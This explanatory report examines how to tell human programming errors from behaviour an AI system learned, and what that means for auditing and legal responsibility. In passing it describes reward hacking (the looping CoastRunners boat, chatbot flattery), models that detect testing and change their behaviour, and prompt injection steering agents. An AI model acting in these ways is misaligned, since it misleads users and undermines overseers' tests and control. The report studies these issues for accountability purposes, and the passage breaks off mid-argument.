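# Telling human programming errors from decisions an AI system learned, and what this means for auditing

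## The claim and where it comes from

Attribution means assigning a harmful act to its cause or causes. It is hard when the act comes from an AI-driven instrument, which is a device or program whose actions an AI system chooses, such as a driverless car, a loan-scoring program or a software agent. People may have put the harmful behaviour into the system on purpose, which is deliberate design. They may have made an unintended fault in the code, objective, data, configuration or safeguards they wrote or chose, which is a programming error in a broad sense. Or the system may have learned the behaviour without anyone specifying or intending it, which is an emergent decision.

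Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni argued in 2016 that no unaided person can tell these causes apart, and concluded that AI systems must examine other AI systems. Amitai Etzioni was a sociologist at George Washington University, and Oren Etzioni was a computer scientist who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

### The bank and the drones

*Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) bases the argument on an imagined lawsuit. For three years, a bank has let an AI program grant and refuse loans. Black applicants sue because the program refuses them disproportionately more often than white applicants. The bank's officials answer that when they chose the software, they stipulated that it must not use race or any surrogate for race, such as zip code. The plaintiffs then point to black applicants whom the bank refused even though their credit scores were at least as good as those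 of white applicants it accepted.

Having found discrimination, the court still has to establish intent, since the law generally punishes deliberate offences more harshly than unintended ones. The bank may have told its programmers to use race and now be denying it, or the program may have "learned" from the data that race is an efficient stand-in for class, education and geography. The court could call an expert programmer, but Etzioni and Etzioni expect her to testify that "no human being can 'read' an AI program" to find out which happened.

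The court they describe does not allow for an honest mistake. If a programmer tried to remove every proxy for race but missed one, he did not follow a racist instruction, and his program did not disobey him. The program learned from what he left in, so the explanation should include both the programmer and the learning. For the programmer to be innocent, the program must also have received race, or data from which it could infer race, because it cannot learn from information it never gets. The expert could at least check this, since a list of inputs is ordinary text.

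*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), an article by the same two authors for computer scientists, added a case with more possible causes. A company has bought several hundred drones from one manufacturer, and the drones keep crashing. Workers opposed to drones may have sabotaged them, the brand may have an unintended design flaw, or the AI system that steers them may be at fault. The two wrote that here too, no human agent can give a definitive answer. They also cited a real case from 2015, in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the International Computer Science Institute found that Google showed advertisements for high-paying executive jobs more often to users whom its algorithm took for men. Google denied intentional discrimination and attributed the effect to advertisers' preferences, which adds the system's customers to the possible causes.

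### What there is to read

The expert's trouble on the witness stand comes from the way people make such programs. A model is the program at the core of an AI system that turns an input into a prediction, a classification or a piece of text. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) describe most current models as networks of simple processing nodes arranged in layers. Each connection between nodes has a weight, a number that represents its strength. During training, an algorithm runs the model on examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its results. People choose the objective, a score that determines what counts as an improvement. For a loan program, it might be how well the predictions match past repayments. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for desirable outputs and a penalty for undesirable ones.

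Nobody writes the weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains that they are just numbers and that separate software has to carry out the operations they encode. An expert who opened the bank's model would find a very long table of figures rather than instructions, and no line would mention race.

Much of what surrounds the model is readable, though. People write the training code, the software that runs the model and the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Many language systems also have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or operating company places before the user's input. A log records which inputs arrived, what the system produced, which tools it called and which settings applied at the time.

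An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures, and how much it can cover depends on what the auditor may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "black-box access" to mean that an auditor can send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the architecture and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. The paper treats access to training data, source code, documentation and logs as a separate kind, called "outside-the-box". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also grades outside evaluators' access by both the information they receive and their view of the model.

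These distinctions matter for the other half of the imagined testimony, in which Etzioni and Etzioni claim that, "above all", no person can trace the steps by which a program reached its decision, because the program keeps no record of them. In a footnote, they cite a *WIRED* article for the point that computers do not keep a list of the many calculations they make. That is a fair description of what computers do by default, but the activations are those steps, and an evaluator with white-box access can record them. The resulting record is enormous, however, and no one can understand it just by reading it.

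Whether the bank ordered its programmers to use race is a question about people, so the court most needs to see the specification, the correspondence, the successive versions of the code and the choice of training data. The arithmetic behind a single refusal would not show whether the bank gave that order.

### Learning, opacity and autonomy

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* gives three reasons why human oversight falls short. AI systems keep learning after release and may stray far from their programmers' guidelines, and no person can follow the changes, let alone in real time. The systems are also opaque, and they are increasingly autonomous, in that they make many choices on their own.

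The examples given for the claim are weaker than its premises. The standard example of learning after release is a driverless car that observes other cars speeding and starts to speed as well. In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni support it with a 2014 BBC report headlined "Google's Driverless Cars Designed to Exceed Speed Limit". The headline suggests that engineers chose the speeding, which would make it an example of design rather than learning. Their example of autonomy is automatic emergency brakes, which stop a car without the driver's input and annoy owners with false alarms. But a threshold that an engineer set too low could also cause false alarms, so the alarms alone don't show whether the fault was programmed or learned.

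In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Etzioni and Etzioni soon revised some of their vocabulary, calling the word "autonomous" misleading and treating autonomy as a continuum. A hammer has none, a basic satellite navigator that compares routes by a criterion people gave it has very little, and one that reroutes around an accident has more. On this account, a speeding car is a malfunctioning tool, and its owners, programmers and manufacturers must answer for the harm. That makes it harder to hold the system at fault separately from its makers. Etzioni and Etzioni kept the learning premise, however, and still relied on "second order, supervisory AI programs" to keep machines within the law.

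The bank case depends mainly on opacity, the condition in which people cannot follow how a system reached its output. In 2016, Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three kinds. The first is intentional concealment, as when a company keeps its algorithm secret. The second is technical illiteracy, where the person looking lacks the knowledge to understand what they see. The third, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls cognitive mismatch, arises because machine learning optimises over a great many dimensions at once, and the result does not fit "human-scale reasoning". In their own summary, the Etzionis call this third kind "scale of application" and include systems that too many programmers have worked on. Those systems pose a different difficulty, since a person can still read a large team's code one file at a time.

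Each kind calls for a different remedy. A court can order a bank to disclose a secret, and an expert witness can make up for a judge's ignorance of statistics. Only the mismatch would leave even the expert unable to explain the system. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, draws a similar line between COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the most capable current models. Any reviewer with statistical training could assess COMPAS if its owner disclosed how it works. Some recent models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to their weights and training logs does not solve this problem. Rost was the only rater of the six governance arrangements compared and offers the pattern as a hypothesis, so it is more a useful distinction than a finding.

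Opacity also depends on who is looking. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice, because it has too many nodes, connections and weights for a human to go through. Human oversight is bounded in this sense, because the people who supervise a system have limited time, expertise and access to it. More time, a court order, a better-trained expert or a tool can shift these limits. Etzioni and Etzioni consider the "unassisted" inspector and the AI examiner, but not the inspector with ordinary statistical software, who can compare thousands of refusals across groups without any AI.

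### The AI Guardians

As a remedy, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* proposes dividing AI into operational systems, which act in the world, and oversight systems, called AI Guardians, which examine the operational ones and keep them within the law. It describes five kinds of oversight system. An interrogator finds out why something happened, as with the drones. An auditor reviews decisions, such as the treatments a hospital's software recommends for intensive-care patients. A monitor in a driverless car checks that what the car learns does not lead it to break the law. An enforcer might warn a military contractor whose computers are repeatedly hacked, and alert its clients or suspend its clearance if it ignores the warnings. An ethics bot infers a person's moral preferences from records of their past behavior and passes them on to the person's devices. For example, it might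 instruct a financial program to invest only in socially responsible companies.

Of these jobs, only the interrogator's requires identifying a cause. A monitor, for example, can compare a car's speed with the limit without determining why the car is speeding. Etzioni and Etzioni give a demanding example for the interrogator, in which a bank's program calls in a cancer patient's loan. The interrogator must establish whether the program used records that someone had illegally obtained from a hospital or doctor's office, or inferred the illness from purchases such as a wig, large amounts of soap and vitamin supplements, a method they describe as legal at the time. It must also determine whether any misuse was deliberate on the part of the programmers or those who hired them, or resulted from the operation of the system.

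They do not say how it would do this. It might question the program, inspect the weights or search the bank's files for hospital records, though a human investigator with a warrant could also search the files. They call for research on expressing laws and values in formal terms, training systems on ethical and legal dilemmas labelled with the desired outcome, and building AI systems that people can safely switch off, but none of this explains how the system would do it. A system trained on such dilemmas might recognise an illegal act, but the training would not teach it how to find out where the act came from.

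The case for Guardians rests instead on their general advantages. Etzioni and Etzioni argue that Guardians have no interests of their own, so they are less likely than human inspectors to violate privacy or intellectual property, and that they need a tiny fraction of the time and resources. Guardians also need not be smarter than the systems they oversee. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* compares them to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the electrical system it protects. The comparison suits a monitor that trips at a set limit, but it lends little support to an interrogator, because a tripped breaker does not show which appliance failed or who wired it. Both papers leave the final say with humans, who can switch off both operational and oversight systems. But a person who cannot trace the operational system's decisions cannot check the interrogator's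 verdict, even with the power to switch the interrogator off. *Keeping AI Legal* acknowledges that it has no new answer to the old question of who guards the guardians.

The argument combines three claims that could be true or false independently: people cannot tell a human cause from a learned one, no usable record exists from which they could tell, and an AI examiner could tell. The third claim does not follow from the first, and the second makes the third harder to support. If nothing preserved the program's steps, the AI examiner has the same material as the human expert (the behaviour, the weights, the code and the paperwork). It would have to be better at reading that material, and only experiments can establish whether it is.

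### What has changed since 2016

Constant learning is the most outdated of the claim's premises. Bengio and colleagues distinguish training, when a model's weights change, from inference, when the trained model applies what it has already learned. Developers of general-purpose systems often update them after release, through further training or by connecting them to databases of recent facts. Most of the AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised run fixed algorithms, according to Rost, and the agency has a special procedure, a predetermined change control plan, for those that evolve after deployment. Etzioni and Etzioni argued that nobody could certify a self-driving car before it took to the road, because its guidance system would change as it drove. That reason does not apply to a model with fixed weights, which stays the same between testing and use, although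 tests before release still predict real-world performance poorly, as Bengio and colleagues stress.

This helps an investigator, because if a system changes in releases, somebody made each change, and it makes sense to ask which version acted and how it differed from the one before. The premise still holds in part, because some systems adapt in use and developers now give many AI agents a memory. An agent with a memory can behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday, even though its weights are the same. The difference can be explained only if someone kept the contents of the memory.

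The claim that AI systems are opaque has held up better, because Bengio and colleagues still describe the inner workings of models as poorly understood. AI systems have become more autonomous, with agents that use tools and pursue goals under little or no human oversight.

The picture of a program that leaves no trace of its reasoning is out of date, because many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can indicate how a model reached its answer, but they are not a transcript of the underlying calculation and may not match it. It is harder to establish what else companies log and how long they keep it, because public knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and deploy their most advanced models is limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists logs, source code and training data among the things an outside assessor may need, and reports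 that outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. An auditor in 2026 may well find that a system's records exist but are held by the company under investigation.

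## What separates a human error from a learned decision

In the imagined bank case, the court asks whether people caused the refusals or the program learned to make them. Usually, both explanations can be true. If a programmer overlooks a proxy for race and the program learns to use it, the refusals result from both a programming error and learning.

People can also use learning to build in a behavior deliberately. A bank that wanted to discriminate without leaving a written rule could supply data from which the program would learn to do so. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* describes a trained program as a mixture of elements that come directly from people, elements that follow logically from what people put in, and elements the system learned statistically from data. People do not necessarily know which are which.

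### Where a cause can enter

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues describe the making of a learned system as a pipeline. People collect a dataset and turn a broad aim into a task that a program can learn. They choose a type of model and a learning procedure, train many versions, keep the one that scores best on some measure, release it and monitor it. They often repeat these steps several times, and a different team or company may handle each. A cause of harm can enter at any of these points:

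- Code: a programmer makes an ordinary mistake, so that the bank's software reads monthly income as annual income and treats most applicants as poor.
- Objective: developers reward the wrong thing. In 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute rewarded a bicycle-riding program for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.
- Data: the bank trains the program on past approvals that reflect its loan officers' prejudices.
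- Training process: developers compare trained versions by their average accuracy and keep one that does badly on a small group of applicants.
- Configuration: the bank sets the score needed for approval too high, or switches off a safeguard that would have sent doubtful cases to a clerk.
- Use: the bank buys a program trained on mortgages and applies it to small-business loans.

These stages are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because a fault at one stage can cause odd behaviour that seems to come from another. In 2018, OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated training tasks, had a bug that could lead a robot to move a table instead of the block on top of it. Anyone watching would think the robot had learned a strange trick, but the problem began with a coding mistake.

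An audit that examines only the code will probably miss many human errors. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) warn against the "fallacy of the broken part", the instinct to find a faulty component and fix it. They cite a 2011 work by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson for the claim that most serious errors and accidents come from flawed requirements, where people asked for the wrong thing, rather than from coding errors. Leveson's work predates most of today's learned systems, so it cannot show how often each stage causes errors in them. But it suggests that the human error may be in a planning document written by someone other than a programmer.

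Reusing other companies' models adds more people to the pipeline, since a small firm may adapt a general-purpose model that a large one trained. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing the resulting harms as a technical challenge that people can meet, though they assert this more than they demonstrate it. Etzioni and Etzioni expected their expert witness to say the opposite.

### A bad objective and a good one

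Two well-known video game failures look alike from the outside but have different causes. In the first, in 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for its score. The developers wanted it to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to loop through three targets and never finish, which earned it a higher score.

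This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. The learning worked properly, but the developers had specified the wrong objective. The behaviour therefore stems from a programming error in the broad sense, even though nobody explicitly programmed the boat to go in circles.

It does not follow that the developers were careless. Joar Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking a formal definition in 2022. A policy is a system's way of choosing its actions, and each policy earns some average score. Let S be the average score under the stated objective and T the average score under the objective that the designers really have in mind. The stated objective is hackable if there are two policies, a and b, for which

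S(b) > S(a) while T(b) < T(a).

Switching from a to b then looks like progress but makes things worse. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when policies may include any mixture of random choices, this is impossible only if S and T rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Almost any imperfect objective is therefore hackable in principle, although training may never find the policy that exploits it. Finding a hack shows that the objective was imperfect. To show negligence, an investigator would also need evidence that the developers could have foreseen the problem, perhaps by watching a few test races.

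The other failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a wrong goal although the objective used in training was correct. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. They rewarded the program for getting the coin, which was what they wanted. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. The program had learned to run to the right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

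An investigator can tell the two apart by scoring the harmful act under the stated objective. CoastRunners gives a high score for looping through the targets, whereas the CoinRun objective gives nothing for running past the coin. In the bank's case, suppose the objective was to agree with past loan officers, who refused creditworthy black applicants. A new refusal of the same kind would score well, so the objective is at fault. Suppose instead that the objective was to predict repayment and the records were accurate, but most borrowers from one district had lost their jobs when a factory closed. The program may learn to treat the district as a sign of default and, years later, refuse residents who would have repaid. Those refusals would score poorly under the objective.

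Goal misgeneralisation can still result from human error, however. Somebody chose training levels in which the coin never moved, and Langosco and colleagues found that moving it in a small share of them made the failure less common. The failure can therefore be traced to a choice of data, and whether that choice was an error depends on whether a competent developer would have noticed the ambiguity.

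The test is also harder to apply to the language models behind chatbots. Developers commonly ask people to rate answers, train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. If the chatbot flatters its users, an investigator has to decide whether the stated objective is the instructions to the raters, the ratings they gave or the second model's predictions. Flattery may earn high predicted ratings but go against the instructions, in which case it is reward hacking if the instructions are the objective, but not if the predictions are.

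### Whether a statistical error is a fault

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that software makers were escaping blame by calling their mistakes "bugs". She used the word for errors of modelling, design and coding alike. Because people thought of bugs as a natural hazard of any large program, nobody had to answer for the damage. Nissenbaum later co-wrote *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which asks whether the excuse has become more believable now that programs learn.

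Cooper and colleagues point out that the line between avoidable and unavoidable errors moves with technology. Better debugging tools turned some bugs that once seemed inevitable into negligence. Machine learning moved the line the other way, because a program that predicts from statistical patterns will sometimes be wrong even if everyone who worked on it did a good job. Developers generally distrust a model that is right 100 per cent of the time, because it probably fits its training examples too closely and will do worse on new ones.

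One example is a program for detecting skin cancer that should be right 94 per cent of the time. Nobody is held responsible for its errors, whether or not it performs as promised. If it does, its developers can describe every wrong diagnosis as expected. If it does much worse, they can call that a bug, when the real reason may be negligence or a difference between the new patients and those in the training data.

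An expected error rate is a weaker excuse than it seems because it doesn't show who is affected by the errors. Suppose the program examines 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have dark skin, and gets 600 of them wrong. If 240 of those errors involve people with dark skin, the program is right for 76 per cent of people with dark skin and 96 per cent of everyone else, while its overall accuracy is still 94 per cent. No single misdiagnosis proves that anyone was at fault, but a developer who broke the results down by skin colour would have found the problem. Some errors have nothing to do with chance. Cooper and colleagues mention models meant to identify criminals from physical characteristics, where the premise is wrong however well the program scores.

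In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, a philosopher then at the University of Kassel, argued that some learning systems have to make mistakes in order to work. A lift system in a tall office building must keep adapting because traffic changes, for example when a week-long conference on one floor starts or ends. The system adapts by trying things out, and a "mistake" is an attempt that went badly. A manufacturer might prove that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but the proof would not prevent any particular passenger from being stranded in the meantime.

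People still decide how freely a system may experiment, and a manufacturer could confine the riskier experiments to a simulator. The argument also does not cover models with fixed weights, whose trial and error happens during training, when developers can still test the results.

Matthias also describes a program that checks patients for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. A false alarm for a healthy patient is a statistical error that follows from this human choice. Matthias holds the programmer blameless, since missing a cancer would be worse. If he is right, tracing a harm to a person's decision does not show that the person made an error.

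### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, because the system's learning produced it. Matthias derives the idea from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires both knowledge of the facts and a real choice. The operator of an ordinary machine is in control, and therefore responsible, when the machine works as its operating manual describes. When it does not, the manufacturer is responsible. But if a machine changes its own rules in use, the manual no longer describes how it behaves.

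Matthias's example is a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was and uses these memories to choose its route. One day it falls into a hole. The operator did not steer it there. The programmer can say the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, because the rover acted on what it had learned after landing. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

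*The Start Button Problem* (2025) disputes the step from unpredictability to lack of control. It argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon could have chosen not to, and remains open to blame if it kills the wrong person. This is a good reason to hold the commander responsible for taking the risk, but a weaker reason to hold him responsible for that particular death, since Matthias requires knowledge as well as choice. Matthias allows, in a footnote, that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, though not for the half hour in which it strands an executive on the 34th floor. The two positions are closer than they look, because the paper is concerned with the decision to use a machine and Matthias with a single thing the machine did.

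Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. In his example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Sparrow considers holding the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible, and finds none of these options satisfactory. The more the machine's choices are its own, he argues, the less it makes sense to blame the people who built it or sent it out. Since he also thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

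The case works only because Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error, that the machine's orders were not confused, and that the machine understood the situation. A real investigator would have to establish all of this, and rule out a bad objective, unrepresentative training data and a wrong setting, before reaching Sparrow's question. The thought experiment shows what would follow if no human error contributed to the bombing, but it doesn't make it easier to find out whether one did.

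*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents. Neither the developer nor the user who gave an agent its task can predict what it will do, and the law does not treat the agent as a person, so the agent might commit a crime for which nobody is responsible. The paper lists several ways in which an agent can depart from its instructions, including misalignment, hallucinations, errors and prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Whether anyone is responsible depends on which of these happened. A prompt injection, for example, has a human author who meant the agent to misbehave, even if the developer and the user are both innocent.

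### Four gaps and the people who deny them

"Responsible" has several meanings, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias dealt with only one of them. They distinguish four gaps:

- The culpability gap: nobody deserves blame, as when many people contribute to an automated car and none of them could have predicted or prevented its crash.
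- The moral accountability gap: people cannot explain their own actions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why the software produced a diagnosis.
- The public accountability gap: officials cannot explain decisions to citizens, for example because a private contractor wrote the welfare agency's software and will not disclose how it works.
- The active responsibility gap: the people who build or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

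Finding the cause of a harm closes only some of these gaps. Investigators might trace the bank's refusals to one biased dataset and still find nobody to blame, because a reasonable engineer would have trusted it. They might also identify a culpable manager while the loan officers still cannot tell applicants why the program rejected them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that learning is not the only source of these problems. Companies and government departments have long divided work so finely that nobody could fairly be blamed for the outcome, and learning systems make this worse.

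Some philosophers reject the alarm about responsibility gaps. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology has not opened one. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes his alternative as corrective responsibility, which concerns what people should put right in the future. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is also more optimistic and challenges the pessimists to defend their view. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter, holds that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* welcomes some gaps.

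Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make the most detailed argument that gaps are tolerable. Bridges and buildings sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would treat AI in the same way, provided that its makers keep failures as rare as technically possible and protect each individual from undue risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are harmless, but argue that the comparison assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care, which engineers have for bridges but which is still disputed for AI.

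Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace this debate to older disagreements about responsibility, especially about the importance of reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Someone who thinks responsibility exists so that victims can direct their resentment at a deserving person will see a responsibility gap where someone who cares mainly about repair and prevention sees none. Better evidence about causes would not end the debate, because these two people could agree on every fact about how the bank's program came to refuse an applicant and still disagree about the gap.

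### Human choices behind learned behaviour

Computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI, including machine learning, "occurs by design". People still design the system even when they automate part of the design process. They choose the learning algorithm and the data, decide when the system has trained enough, choose the tests that are supposed to show this, and decide whether to keep testing if the system goes on learning. They can easily document each of these decisions, and a court or regulator can ask for the documents.

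An expert could investigate a learned system without understanding its weights. Bryson compares the task with a company audit, in which auditors look for records, and perhaps witnesses, to establish whether people followed proper procedures. They never try to explain the synapses in the employees' brains. If a learned system's records are missing, Bryson suggests that the law could treat the failure to keep them as negligence.

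Her argument shows that human choices lie behind every learned behaviour, including the ones that worry Matthias, but not that any of those choices was mistaken. The people who sent the rover to Mars decided that it would learn, and may have documented that decision perfectly, but it still fell into the hole. The records Bryson describes would show whether they had first tested it on similar ground, which would help distinguish poor work from bad luck.

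Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. He separates blame from answerability, the duty to explain oneself to those one has harmed. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to treat the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. He owes the family an answer, even if it is only that he took every care.

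If an AI system replaces the driver, many people may meet the same condition, including the engineers who wrote the control software, the testers, the compliance officers, the designers of the warning display and the user. Members of the public seem to think similarly. *The Accountability Horizon* cites empirical work by Noh in which laypeople spread responsibility over networks of humans and AI systems, although this is evidence of what people believe, not of who is responsible. Kiener offers his view as the best explanation of cases like the lorry driver's, but says the argument for it is not conclusive. His view also depends on identifying who caused the harm, which is difficult when a dozen people contributed.

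### Causes that come in degrees

Under the usual test of causation, something caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Suppose a bank's program refused an applicant because of his race, which it could infer from either his postcode or his shopping history, and the bank had left both in the data. Removing just one would not have changed the decision, so by this test neither caused the refusal.

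The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause that handles such cases. It begins with a model, a list of facts and equations that show how each depends on the others. In plain words, a fact is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. Both the fact and the outcome really occurred. There is some arrangement of the other facts in which the outcome depends on this one, so that it happens with the fact and does not happen without it. And the cause includes nothing superfluous. (The full definition puts further limits on which arrangements count.)

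In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern added a degree of responsibility. A cause scores 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of her voters is decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If she wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote was decisive, so each scores 1/6.

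Applied to the bank, suppose a refusal occurs if the bank trained on biased past approvals and also left in either the postcode or the shopping data:

refusal = biased approvals AND (postcode OR shopping data)

All three were present. The program learned a weight from them that counts against applicants from black neighbourhoods, and that weight produced the refusal.

| Fact | What else would have to change first | k | Degree of responsibility |
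|---|---|---|---|
| The bank trained on biased approvals | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| The bank left in the postcode | The bank removes the shopping data | 1 | 1/2 |
| The bank left in the shopping data | The bank removes the postcode | 1 | 1/2 |
| The program learned the weight | Nothing | 0 | 1 |

The learned weight lies on the path between the bank's choices and the refusal. It scores 1 because changing it alone would have prevented the refusal, and the biased approvals score 1 for the same reason. Neither score reduces the other, and the four scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of blame. On this account, both the bank and the program caused the refusal, the bank by way of the program.

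The scores depend on how the investigator describes the case. If she treats leaving in both kinds of data as one decision, it scores 1, instead of being two decisions that score 1/2 each. If a bank left in ten interchangeable proxies for race, each would score only 1/10, although the bank had behaved worse. The scores measure causation, not fault, so the applicant's decision to apply would also score 1 if someone added it to the model. Software can calculate the scores once it has the equation, but in a real case the equation is what the investigator is trying to discover.

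Chockler and Halpern defined a separate degree of blame to account for what people knew. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations a person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. Suppose an engineer knew that the proxies were in the data and thought there was a one in twenty chance that the past approvals were biased. Her blame for using the proxies is 1/20, even though her responsibility for the outcome turned out to be 1. If colleagues had warned her about the loan officers, an investigator might instead use the estimate a careful engineer would have made, say one in two, which would raise her blame to 1/2.

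Separating causal responsibility from blame makes much of the disagreement between Bryson and Matthias look easier to resolve. Bryson is right that human choices are among the causes of learned behaviour, and those choices often score 1 for causal responsibility. Matthias is also right that the people who made them may deserve almost no blame if they could not have anticipated the result. A responsibility gap is then a case of high causal responsibility and very low blame. Whether a particular harm is such a case depends on what the system's makers knew and tested.

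### When the choice is real

A human choice lies behind nearly every learned weight, so a system's behavior often can't be attributed to only the human or only the AI. But a few narrower questions do have an either-or answer.

Intent depends on whether the bank's officials told the programmers to use race, and a learned weight does not change whether they did.

The choice between human error and learned decision is also real when a hand-written part of the system and a learned part could each have produced the act by itself. A bank's software might combine a learned score with a hand-written rule that rejects certain postcodes. If the learned score would have approved an applicant but the rule rejected him, the rule alone caused the refusal. An engineer can check this by removing the rule and having the software process the application again. If the software still rejects him, the learned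 score was also enough to cause the refusal, and deleting the rule will not end the discrimination.

An investigator may need to know whether the people whose choices led to a harmful behaviour made an error. This requires comparing their choices with what competent people would have done at the time. If a careful team would have chosen the same objective, data and tests and ended up with the same behaviour, the system learned it without anyone making a mistake. But if ordinary checks would have caught the behaviour, omitting them was an error, even though the system learned the behaviour by itself.

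## What can be proved from a system's behaviour and code

Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a bank for loans, 3,000 of them black and 7,000 white. Every postcode belongs to a neighbourhood that is either mostly black or mostly white, and for 95 per cent of the applicants it matches their own race. The other 500 are mismatched: 250 black applicants live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and 250 white applicants live in mostly black ones. The bank's program scores each application on income and repayment history and approves anyone with at least 100 points. Consider three versions of this program, all of which receive a form that states both race and postcode:

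- Model A contains a rule, written by a programmer, that takes 20 points off every black applicant.
- Model B learned from past decisions to take 20 points off every applicant from a mostly black neighbourhood.
- Model C takes the same 20 points off the same people as model B, but a programmer wrote the penalty by hand.

Models A and B are hard to tell apart from the bank's overall figures. Each penalises exactly 3,000 people. Model A penalises all the black applicants, while model B penalises 2,750 black applicants and 250 white ones. The two models give different scores only to the 500 mismatched applicants, and most of them get the same decision from both, because a 20-point penalty changes the decision only for someone who would otherwise score between 100 and 119. If one applicant in ten falls in that range, the models lead to different decisions for 50 of the 10,000 applicants.

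An auditor who can submit her own applications has a much easier task. She invents an applicant, raises his income step by step until the program barely approves him, then resubmits the form, changing only his race or his postcode. Changing his race affects model A's decision but changing his postcode does not, while the opposite is true of model B. She can repeat this paired test with as many invented applicants as she likes.

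The test identifies which input the program uses, but not whether a programmer wrote the penalty or the program learned it. A program that receives race as an input could learn a 20-point penalty for race, and it would then give the same results as model A. The auditor can tell A from B because they do different things, not because one was written and the other learned.

Models B and C give the same answer to every possible form. Any test of behaviour consists of submitting forms and reading the answers, so no test can separate them, however many forms the auditor submits. An AI examiner would do no better than a person. The two models differ only in their history, which is what the court wanted to know about the Etzionis' bank.

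Inspecting the program sometimes shows whether a programmer wrote the penalty or the system learned it. If model C's penalty is a line of code with a list of postcodes, anyone who reads code can find it. But the programmer could instead have typed −20 into the table of weights, where model B keeps its learned penalty, and the two files could then be identical in every digit. A learned weight would more likely be something like −19.83, so a round number would be suspicious, but an engineer may have rounded all the learned weights to save memory. An unrounded number wouldn't be conclusive either, since someone hiding the edit may have typed −19.83.

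A system's behaviour can show what it does, but not how it came to do it. Sometimes even a complete copy of the system is not enough to establish that history.

### Goals and mistakes

An auditor may also want to know whether a harmful act was a mistake or exactly what the system was aiming at. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle this either. They describe an agent by two things: a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, where

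π = p(R).

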